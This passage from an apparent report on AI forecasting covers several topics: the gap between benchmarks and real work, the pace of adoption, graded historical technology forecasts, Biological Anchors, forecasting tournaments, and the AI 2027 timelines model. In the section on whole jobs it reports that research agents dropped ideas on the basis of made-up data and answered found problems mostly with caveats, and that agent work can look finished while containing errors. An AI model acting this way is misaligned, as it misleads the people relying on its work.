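The reply is correct if AI improves as fast on real work as it does on benchmarks. The gap then amounts to a delay of about two years, so a forecaster who expects AI to manage month-long tasks on a benchmark in 2027 should expect it to manage them in a company in 2029. Benchmark performance will have improved further by then, so the gap never closes, but most people care more about what AI can do in real work. If the doubling time on real tasks is 18 months, the same gap would push the date into the mid-2030s. The growth rate on real tasks therefore matters much more than the size of the gap, and we know the least about it. Google has published figures for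 only one period, which isn't enough to calculate a growth rate.

### From tasks to a whole job

An agent that succeeds half the time saves less than half the work, because someone has to check each attempt. Suppose a task takes a person three hours and checking the agent's attempt takes 30 minutes. If the attempt has failed, the person does the whole task. With a success rate of 23%, the average time falls from 180 minutes to 169, a saving of 6%. With a success rate of 46%, it falls to 127 minutes, a saving of 29%, so doubling the success rate saves almost five times as much time.

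But if checking takes 90 minutes, using even the better agent takes more time than it saves. TechRadar reports that work by OpenAI's agents can look finished but contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Checking time could therefore determine whether agents are worth using, and automatically scored benchmarks don't measure it. The example also suggests why effects on a job can be small for years and then grow quickly.

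A job is also more than a set of tasks. Marcus notes that a software engineer may oversee projects that last months or years. Somebody has to decide what to build, notice when a plan is failing and drop it. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test of this kind of work by Narayanan and Kapoor's group at Princeton. The group gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars for computing and six days. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

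The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them on the basis of poor or made-up data. They abandoned their most ambitious goals within a day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. When their own automated reviews found problems, they mostly added caveats to the paper. Both agents stopped with more than half of the budget for AI use unspent.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But several of the failures, such as ignoring an explicit length limit, have little to do with taste. They also don't look like deep limits of the technology. Better training might well fix them within a year or two, which would remove much of the evidence for a gap between tasks and jobs.

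OpenAI's interviews with its researchers point to a similar division of labour, with some signs of change. The researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One of them credited Codex with key insights. Another said the idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Infobae also reports that one researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

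### From firms to the economy

Faster workers don't always increase a firm's output. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang studied this in software, and MIT Sloan described their results in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

Someone still has to test the new code, fit it into a product and decide to release it, and demand for new apps is limited. These counts may also leave out some benefits, such as fewer faults in existing programs. Even so, a forecaster who saw only the coding figures would have overestimated the growth in finished software about sixfold.

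Adoption across the economy is growing at a moderate pace. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI in the US Census Bureau's business survey rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, six percentage points a year, half of all firms would use AI in a little under five years. If the share instead kept growing by the same proportion, it would take less than three. Either would be fast for a new technology, but the survey counts a firm as a user whether it uses AI to write an occasional email or to run its warehouse.

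AI's effect on productivity depends on the share of working hours that involve AI and how much time it saves in them. If AI saved 29% of the time in 30% of all working hours, the same output would take about 9% less labour. Spread over ten years, that would add just under one percentage point to yearly productivity growth. Economists would consider this a major boom, but it is far smaller than the transformation the fast-effects hypothesis predicts. An effect that large would require AI to take over most work, or to speed up invention so much that new products drive growth.

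### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's effects will come slowly. They class AI with electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They argue that AI methods, useful products and adoption each advance at their own speed, so methods can improve within months while the large economic effects take decades.

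They give several reasons. Where mistakes are dangerous, people rightly demand evidence before they rely on a system. One American company's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had done well in the company's own checks but missed two thirds of the cases once hospitals used it. Developers often learn about such failures only through real use, and they can't speed up this learning much because early mistakes can kill people or lose money.

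Organisations are slow to change, too. When factories first bought electric motors, many put one where the steam engine had been. The large gains came after owners redesigned their buildings and production lines around many small motors and retrained their workers, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something similar with AI, because a firm that adds a chatbot to its old way of working gets only part of the benefit.

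They also distinguish trying AI from relying on it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours involved it. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125% to 0.875%.

The comparison with electricity has weaknesses. AI needs no new wiring in the customer's building, and a better model can reach every user overnight. Unlike electric motors, AI might also help firms reorganise, for instance by learning how a firm works and rewriting its software. New firms can avoid having to reorganise by building around AI from the start. OpenAI went from half an agent workday per researcher to almost six in five months, so adoption can be very fast where there are no obstacles.

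OpenAI is close to the best case, however, because its staff build the agents, understand their faults and don't need a regulator's permission to use them. A hospital or a bank has none of these advantages. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for institutions like these and weakest for software and research, where mistakes are easier to find and undo. AI could transform those two fields within a decade while much of the economy changes slowly, and neither hypothesis describes that outcome well.

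A forecaster can separate predictions about AI's capabilities from predictions about its economic effects by forecasting economic growth for each speed of AI progress. Ezra Karger and colleagues (2026) had economists, AI specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts) do this for slow, moderate and rapid progress. Suppose someone gives these three cases probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%, and expects the economy to grow by 2%, 2.5% and 5% a year in them. The overall forecast is then about 2.9%. A higher score on the Epoch index should raise the 20% probability of rapid progress without changing the 5% growth forecast. That forecast depends on how firms would use rapidly improving AI, so only evidence about firms should change it.

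Evidence against the slow-effects hypothesis would have to come from the later steps in the chain. If the share of working hours that involve AI doubled every year or so, or if hospitals and banks began letting AI act without a person checking each decision, adoption would be moving faster than Narayanan and Kapoor's argument allows. Their argument would also be weaker if the amount of finished software grew as fast as the amount of code, or if productivity growth stayed well above the usual one to two percent for several years.

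The fast-effects hypothesis can be proved wrong just as clearly. If time horizons reach a month in 2027 but firms in 2030 still produce only slightly more with slightly fewer people, a two-year delay between benchmark gains and their effects on real work would not explain such small changes.

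## How long-range technology forecasts have fared

Thousands of older technology forecasts have reached their target dates and can now be checked, unlike forecasts for 2036. The best-known list is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. They named a hundred innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century, including pervasive business use of computers and human hibernation lasting months or years. By most counts, a little under half arrived in time. We can't conclude much from that figure without knowing how strict the graders were and how surprising the correct forecasts would have seemed in 1967.

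### How to grade an old forecast

A forecast needs a date and wording precise enough to check. In 1977 a group of energy forecasters predicted that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000, which can be checked against statistics. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) contrasts such forecasts with a less precise one from 1964, which said that a central data storage facility "with wide access for general or specialized information retrieval" would be in use between 1971 and 1991.

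The forecast's grade depends on what "wide access" means. If it means access for thousands of people, computer networks provided it in the 1970s and the forecast was right. If it means millions, the forecast came true around 1990, barely in time. If it means billions, it came true in about 2005, fourteen years late.

The judge should also have nothing to gain from the result. Andy Hines, who runs a graduate programme in foresight at the University of Houston, estimated that his and his colleagues' forecasts were about 67% accurate. He put on his "tough grading hat" for Kahn and Wiener's list, and marked 49% of its forecasts correct and another 25% close. Counting the close ones as correct would have given 74%. The roboticist Rodney Brooks also grades himself, but he makes it easy for others to check his work. In *Predictions Scorecard* (2019), he began an annual review of his predictions,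 which have dates running to 2050, and he leaves the original text unedited.

A score also needs to be compared with a baseline. Someone who predicts that the world will have more than five billion people in 2036 will almost certainly be right but deserves no credit. A poll of educated people from the time of the forecast or a simple extension of the existing trend would be a good baseline, but these are often unavailable for old forecasts.

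Finally, graders need to know how confident the forecaster was. They usually score probability forecasts with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts from industry and universities grade Kahn and Wiener's list on a five-point scale, from "a truly remarkable prediction that has materialized" to "What were they thinking?" About 45% of the items counted as accurate, meaning their average grade was at least as good as the second-best category. For computers and communication, the share was about 80%, far higher than in any other field.

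The experts agreed most on plainly worded items, such as satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and least on vague ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list of a hundred innovations. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, rejects a milder reading, that they meant only that most items had a good chance. His reason is that the book also lists "less likely" innovations with probabilities of up to about 83%, so those on the main list should have had higher probabilities.

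At 92.5% confidence and 45% accuracy, the Brier score is 0.47, and even at 83% confidence it is 0.39. Someone who knew nothing about technology and gave every item a 50% chance would have scored a much better 0.25. Kahn and Wiener knew a lot about technology, and some of their correct forecasts may have been impressive, but we can't tell how many without a baseline from 1967.

### Trend lines, experts and distance

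Larger collections of forecasts allow comparisons between methods. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods, and when they were short-range rather than long-range. Expert forecasts were the most likely to come true at some point, but quantitative methods were better at predicting when.

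In a later, larger study for the US Defense Department, analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and were able to check 1,055, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Forecasts based on numerical trends again did best. But the analysts couldn't build a model that predicted which forecasts would succeed, so a forecast's method and horizon still don't explain most of the variation.

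Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, then paid for a study of forecasts at least ten years ahead, on subjects from population to energy. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 435 of them. Unless a forecast gave its own range of dates, it counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period before or after the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could miss by three years. Overall, 35% of the forecasts succeeded.

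| Method | Forecasts checked | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a measured trend | 80 | 48% |
| Analysing a trend without a numerical fit | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Gaming and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 61 | 16% |

The table is weaker evidence against experts than it seems, because all but one of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single RAND study, Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). The data storage forecast also came from that study. The lead for measured trends is fragile too, because half of the successes came from one NASA report. Without that report, forecasts based on measured trends succeeded 37% of the time, about as often as those based on models.

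Success rates hardly changed with the length of the forecast, at 34% for ten years, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. The grading rule probably explains much of this, since it allows an eighteen-year window for a thirty-year forecast but only a six-year window for a ten-year one. The percentages therefore don't show that people can date events thirty years away as precisely as events ten years away.

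The rule also produced some odd grades. A 1978 forecast put the share of working-age Canadian women with jobs in 1990 at 55.2%, fairly close to the actual 58.5%. But as Open Philanthropy pointed out, the study treated it as a prediction of when the share would first reach 55.2%. That happened in 1985, just outside the window, so the study marked the forecast as failed.

Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, advises against drawing major conclusions from it. He looked for a large, varied collection of forecasts made ten or more years ahead that avoided such problems, but didn't find one. Philip Tetlock's study of political experts came closest, because Tetlock asked precise questions in advance and recorded probabilities. But the results he published in 2005 were mostly for periods of up to five years. On average, experts' probabilities were off by about 15 percentage points one to two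 years ahead and 16 points at the longer range. We can't assume that accuracy keeps falling this slowly over ten years.

### A better record in military technology

Some long-range forecasts have done much better. In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti assessed 1990s predictions about the weapons and equipment of 2020, including unmanned systems, missiles and electronic warfare. Their later summary, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), put the accuracy at 76% or better, depending on what counts as accurate.

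One likely reason is that armed forces plan far ahead. Kott wrote in War on the Rocks that a major programme commonly takes about two decades from concept to first use, after ten or more years of basic research. A well-informed officer in 1995 could therefore find much of the equipment of 2020 in laboratories and budgets. AI companies order chips and build data centres a few years ahead, so their plans might similarly help with forecasts for 2028, but much less with forecasts for 2036.

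### The forecasts people remember

Anecdotes are an even worse guide than these studies because people remember the striking cases. If a thousand people each make one bold forecast with a 2% chance of coming true, about twenty will be right by luck and may look like visionaries, an effect called *survivorship bias*. The remedy is to grade all of a person's predictions, including the forgotten ones.

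People also remember striking failures. A well-known example is the prediction of a world market for five computers, usually credited to Thomas Watson of IBM, though there's no good evidence that he said it. Steven Schnaars and Sergio Carvalho reviewed publications up to 1964 about computers. According to the abstract reproduced by the IT History Society, they concluded that only experts writing before 1950 failed to foresee how computers would change people's lives.

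In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to grade predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He explained in *The track record of futurists seems fine* that he wanted people who had thought seriously about something like AI but clearly weren't famous for having been right. Arb gave two points for an unambiguously right prediction, one for an ambiguous case or near miss, and none for an unambiguously wrong one. Karnofsky thought Asimov and Clarke did respectably and Heinlein did badly.

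These grades are a matter of judgement too. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, later had a language model extract and grade the predictions in an article by Asimov. Ten of the extracted predictions matched ones on Arb's list, and the model gave seven of them the same score as Arb. One model's count of the predictions in the article ranged from 6 to 17. Spicer thought a better prompt could bring the scores much closer to Arb's, but that would show only that the model had learned Arb's standards.

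### Ray Kurzweil and accelerating returns

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions are the obvious test case for forecasts of acceleration. According to his "law of accelerating returns", people use each generation of technology to build the next, so progress is exponential and the rate of growth itself rises. In 2001 he calculated that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

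Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains detailed predictions for 2009 and 2019. He graded the 2009 set himself and, in Hines's account, claimed that 78% were exactly right and only 3% wrong. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had volunteers grade the 2009 predictions, and they judged about half right and half wrong. When Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, the volunteers judged more than half of the predictions plainly false.

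Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 were more accurate about computing power than about how people would use it. He expected a $1,000 computer to perform about a trillion calculations per second, and a PC with a good graphics card could. He also expected people to create most text by speaking to their computers, but they were still typing in 2009 and in 2019, by which time he had expected keyboards to be rare.

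His computing forecast for 2019 tests the law better because it required growth to speed up. He predicted that $1,000 would by then buy 20,000 trillion calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain. Rising from one trillion to that level in ten years takes a little over 14 doublings, or one about every eight months. In 2019 a graphics card at roughly that price could perform about a hundred trillion low-precision calculations per second, which implies a doubling every 18 months. Computing power kept growing exponentially but without the predicted acceleration, and the forecast was too high by a factor of about 200.

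Kurzweil's most famous forecast, human-level AI by 2029, can't be judged yet. It seemed eccentric in 1999 but no longer does. If it comes true, he will have been right about the date even though hardware is much more expensive than he expected, partly because companies compensated by spending enormous sums on chips.

### Too early on society, too late on computing

Kahn and Wiener overestimated change in some areas and underestimated it in others. The economist John Kay points out that someone in 1966 who projected the historic pace of change in materials, transport, medicines and daily life would have expected far more than happened. Electronics was the one large area where that person would have expected too little. Some of the changes that didn't happen were technically possible, such as the automated grocery store, which Kay says people didn't want.

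Forecasts of falling costs have often been too cautious, as with the solar projections described earlier, though Kurzweil's 2019 computing forecast was an exception. Fye et al. and Mullins both found that forecasts overall were as likely to be too early as too late. Opposite errors in different fields could cancel out in these overall results, so they don't rule out a consistent bias in a particular field.

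### What to assume about a ten-year AI forecast

Suppose someone predicts in December 2026 that AI will do half of all office work by 2036. Of the 47 ten-year forecasts in Mullins's study, 16 came true within the allowed window. A reader who knows nothing else might therefore put the chance of this happening between 2033 and 2039 at about one in three. This is a rough starting point, because those forecasts covered many subjects and some were much bolder than others.

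A forecaster who claims to be 90% sure should be able to show a record of well-calibrated long-range forecasts, which hardly anyone has. Kahn and Wiener's items came true about half as often as they expected. One book is too little evidence to justify halving every stated probability, but accepting 90% without lowering it would be a bigger mistake.

The record gives decent grounds for expecting computing to keep getting cheaper, weaker grounds for expecting it to get cheaper at an increasing rate, and still weaker grounds for predicting the year by which offices will have changed.

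We can't estimate how likely a runaway is from these collections, because none of them contains a technology that took over the research needed to improve itself. A low success rate for ordinary forecasts is therefore only weak evidence against a runaway. The collections also don't rule out a plateau, since a technology can improve for decades and then stop.

New Space Economy recommends attaching earlier checkpoints to any long-range forecast. For the office forecast, the checkpoints might be the share of working hours in 2029 and 2032 that AI handles without a person checking the result. Unless the forecaster gives figures for those years, nobody can tell before 2036 whether the forecast is on track.

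## How forecasts about AI have fared since 2020

Forecasts about AI are hard to grade because most of them concern the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which hasn't happened. AGI roughly means an AI that can do almost any mental work as well as a person. Graders can still check what forecasters expected along the way, such as computing budgets, test scores and company revenue.

### Biological Anchors

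In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a forecast usually called Biological Anchors. It compares the computation needed to train an AGI with the computation a developer could use, both counted in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). Nobody knew how much training an AGI would take, so Cotra made five guesses, one being that an AGI would need about as much computing capacity as a human brain, and took a weighted average. GPT-3, the most advanced AI at the time, had taken about 10²³ FLOPs to train.

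The usable amount grows every year by a factor *g*, which is the growth in spending times the growth in FLOPs per dollar times the growth in the efficiency of algorithms. If *g* stays constant, the two amounts meet after

years = log(FLOPs needed / FLOPs available) / log *g*

Cotra's median date was in the early 2050s. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* in Astral Codex Ten found the forecast's premises largely sound. AI did improve mainly because developers used more computing power, and treating better algorithms as equivalent to more computing power also worked. He thinks the date is about twenty years too late, but that estimate could still turn out to be wrong because it relies on today's forecasts, which mostly fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

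The inputs to Cotra's forecast are easier to check. Alexander relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared them with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing, but she left out the growing length of training runs. Her largest error was on algorithms. She expected them to improve by 30% a year, but they improved by about 200%, so the computing needed for a given result fell by about two-thirds each year.

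Cotra's main source on algorithms was a study of image recognition. It found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, an early program, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra then lowered this rate, reasoning that researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at an AI that doesn't exist yet. Her reasoning was sensible, but the adjustment made the forecast worse. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to discover, than on easy ones like matching AlexNet. On a logarithmic scale, about a third of the error came from Cotra's adjustment and the rest from the choice of task. She had warned that she'd spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

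Algorithms alone may not explain twenty years. The table shows how long it takes to close a trillionfold gap between the FLOPs needed and the FLOPs available. The gap and the twofold growth rate are invented, and the other rates come from Alexander's article.

| Yearly growth in computing used | Algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year | Algorithms improve 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 29 years | 15 years |
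| 3.6-fold | 18 years | 12 years |

Correcting the assumption about algorithmic progress takes 14 years off the forecast in the first row but only 6 in the second. Underestimating computing growth therefore increases the effect of an error about algorithms, so Cotra's omission of longer training runs probably mattered more than its size suggests.

In 2023 Tom Davidson added a feedback loop in which AI helps with AI research, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. He still seems to have set the feedback too low. In November 2026 he wrote in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) that if METR's findings are right, AI already speeds up AI research much more than he had expected.

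### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. The tournament brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results.

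| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts' first three probabilities aren't bad misses individually, since events with a 25% chance happen a quarter of the time. The superforecasters' probabilities are harder to excuse. Both groups gave all four results a probability below one half, so both underestimated AI. But this is weaker evidence than four independent misses would be, because a single mistake about the pace of language models would have made all four forecasts too low.

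The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, and this made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts' better record on AI therefore does not by itself show that they understood the technology better.

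Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, as the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also reports. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public. Individual forecasters did not beat two trivial rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". Many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, where such rules do well. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the rule that the current trend will continue.

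Accuracy on these questions was also almost unrelated to people's views on long-term risk, so we can't tell from the tournament whether optimists or pessimists about AI risk are better forecasters. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%.

### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

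In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) launched a regular survey of 339 experts in computer science, economics, AI policy and the AI industry. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which reports the panel's 2026 timelines, defines AGI as AI that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI arrives by then, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

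Without that condition, the panel's median would be later than 2050, because an 80% chance that AGI arrives, with half of that probability before 2050, gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

The organisers say that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is the same direction of error as in 2022, even though this panel was chosen after ChatGPT had made AI's progress obvious. That makes it harder to defend treating the panel's median as a neutral starting point. It doesn't show that 2050 is too late, because a model can do very well on benchmarks and still be worse than a good professional in some occupation.

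### Surveys that depend on the wording

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed much larger numbers of AI researchers. Its 2023 survey, published by Katja Grace and colleagues as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 respondents and is the source of the 69-year gap described earlier between two similar milestones.

Survey answers also depend on how the question is asked. A survey can ask in which year AGI will have a 50% chance of existing, or how likely AGI is by 2043. Someone with a settled view would give consistent answers to both. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites huge differences between answers to the two forms in the 2023 survey as a sign that most experts haven't thought much about the subject. In AI Impacts' surveys, asking for a probability has tended to produce later dates. For instance, a respondent might name 2043 as the year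 when AGI has a 50% chance of existing, but give only 30% when asked about 2043 directly.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task also moved 13 years earlier, and the median for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, so some revision was reasonable. But a median that can shift by 48 years within about a year, and by 69 years when the wording changes from "tasks" to "occupations", is too imprecise to be judged right or wrong. These surveys are better evidence that researchers disagree and are unsure than evidence for any particular date.

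### The error on benchmarks changed direction

After 2022, forecasters learned to expect rapid progress, and some then expected too much. In a public survey in December 2024, Cotra registered predictions for the end of 2025. She reports in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that her predictions were somewhat too high for benchmark scores and much too low for AI companies' revenue.

Other respondents erred the same way. They predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix faults in real software, would reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached 81%. They also underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Raising every benchmark forecast to correct for the bias of 2022 would have made these forecasts worse.

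The revenue result is surprising because critics often say AI forecasts overrate tests and ignore the obstacles in real firms. But customers may pay for a product before they know whether it saves them any time.

### The model behind *AI 2027*

Scenarios contain many predictions, so graders have more to check. Kokotajlo wrote one in 2021 called *What 2026 Looks Like*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader who missed the publication date could have taken it for a slightly garbled history of the next four years. Alexander, who wrote that post, was by then Kokotajlo's co-author. Survivorship bias also makes the scenario's success weaker evidence than it seems.

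Its successor, *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, included a model of when a *superhuman coder* would arrive. This is an AI that can do any coding task a leading AI company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One of the model's two methods extended METR's 80% time horizon from 15 minutes to a threshold. Eli Lifland, a superforecaster and one of the scenario's authors, set the threshold at ten years of work, while another forecaster on the project set it at a month and a half.

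The argument is mostly about the curve between those points. In nearly half of the model's runs, the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. Adding these up gives

months for *n* doublings = 45 × (1 − 0.9^*n*)

The total stays below 45 months for any *n*, and the horizon becomes infinite at 45 months. In this report's terms the growth is hyperbolic, like von Foerster's population curve. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, a computational physicist writing as titotal objected that choosing this kind of growth largely determines the answer, and pointed out that the curve reaches infinity at the same time whatever the starting horizon is.

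The table gives the time needed to reach Lifland's threshold, counting 2,000 working hours as a year. It leaves out the model's further speed-ups from AI helping with research.

| Starting horizon | Doubling time stays at 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

With the shrinking doubling time, starting from an AI sixty billion times less capable delays the predicted arrival by only eight months. A Reddit user ran the actual model with the 15-nanosecond start. The most common arrival date was still mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035 because many runs used the other curve.

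titotal is right about the mathematics, and also right that the original model treated the 10% as certain and gave little reason for it. In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the authors agreed that their reasoning had been underdeveloped but stood by the shape of the curve. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length has, by METR's definition, an infinite time horizon. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of computing, then the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. They also think that the skills needed for a two-year task are mostly the same as for a one-year task, so later doublings should be easier.

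The first of these arguments shows only that doubling times must shrink eventually, not that they had started to shrink in 2025 or that each is a tenth shorter than the last. Later data don't settle either point. The disputed curve gives about 5.6 doublings over the 20 months from April 2025, an average of one every 3.6 months. That matches the latest reported doubling time, but so would a steady exponential with the same doubling time.

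The authors paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, including a bug that alone had made the date nine months too early. These fixes, along with corrections from another critic and from the authors themselves, moved this method's median, with Lifland's settings, from August 2027 to November 2029. They also lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The authors call such corrections normal in a young field, and add that fixing a few inputs would move Davidson's median from around 2040 to around 2030. That is a fair defence of publishing models, but it also means that mistakes in the inputs or code can move a published median by two to ten years, which the error bars on these charts don't include.

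Lifland hadn't fully trusted the model. It gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but his own median was 2030 because he allowed for mistakes he hadn't found. *The practical value of flawed models* takes a similar position from outside the team. It defends using imperfect models, although its author had set the probability of the faster-than-exponential curve to about zero in an earlier look at the code.

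### Was reality keeping up with the scenario?

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025. It expressed each result as a pace, where 100% means events happened on schedule and 50% means they took twice as long. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace at about 65%. At that pace, an event that the scenario placed 20 months after publication would take about 31 months.

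Among the scenario's worst misses was its prediction that the best SWE-bench score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The score rose to only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue slightly beat the prediction, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The 80% time horizon advanced at 104% of the pace in a central run of the model, but at only 66% of the pace in the originally published curve, which contained an error.

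The 65% depends on the averaging method. The authors averaged within categories first because 7 of their 15 individual predictions were about computing power. Averaging the individual predictions directly gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The authors graded their own predictions, as Kurzweil did, but they published their reasons and a spreadsheet that others can check.

By August, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a range of 70% to 90% and used 75% for projections. Some of this rise may not reflect faster AI progress, because the authors had dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had done badly. They also recorded clear misses, and considered the biggest to be public interest in AI, which hadn't grown on the survey they had chosen. China's government had also not merged its AI companies' efforts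 into one project.

The score for how much AI speeds up research on AI software, the quantity that drives the scenario's later explosion, was also much lower than most. One author told Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of the starting level. Growth since then looked better than the score suggests. That explanation is reasonable, but it also means the team was wrong about the state of AI research when it wrote the scenario.

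*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, also predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of its major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would lose their importance.

### Later, earlier, then much earlier

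The AI 2027 authors have changed their dates several times, and the changes are easy to misread because the milestone changed too. An *automated coder* is an AI good enough that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. This is a slightly weaker standard than the superhuman coder. A *superhuman AI researcher* does research as well as coding, and is good enough that a company would rather have only these AIs than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The last milestone is *top-expert-dominating AI*, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work.

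| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Before the METR report | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The December dates prompted news stories about a delay. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says several of these stories, including one in The Guardian, contained substantial errors. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was already 2028 when *AI 2027* came out.

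Other forecasters also became more cautious in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, explains that he lowered his chance of fully automated AI research before 2028 because he had thought progress that year might be unusually fast, and it was not.

The April revision came partly from METR's revised test and several new models, which pointed to faster growth in time horizons. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Cutting the requirement to a third removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at four months a doubling. So perhaps a third of his revision came from changing the requirement, a judgment that no measurement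 could have settled.

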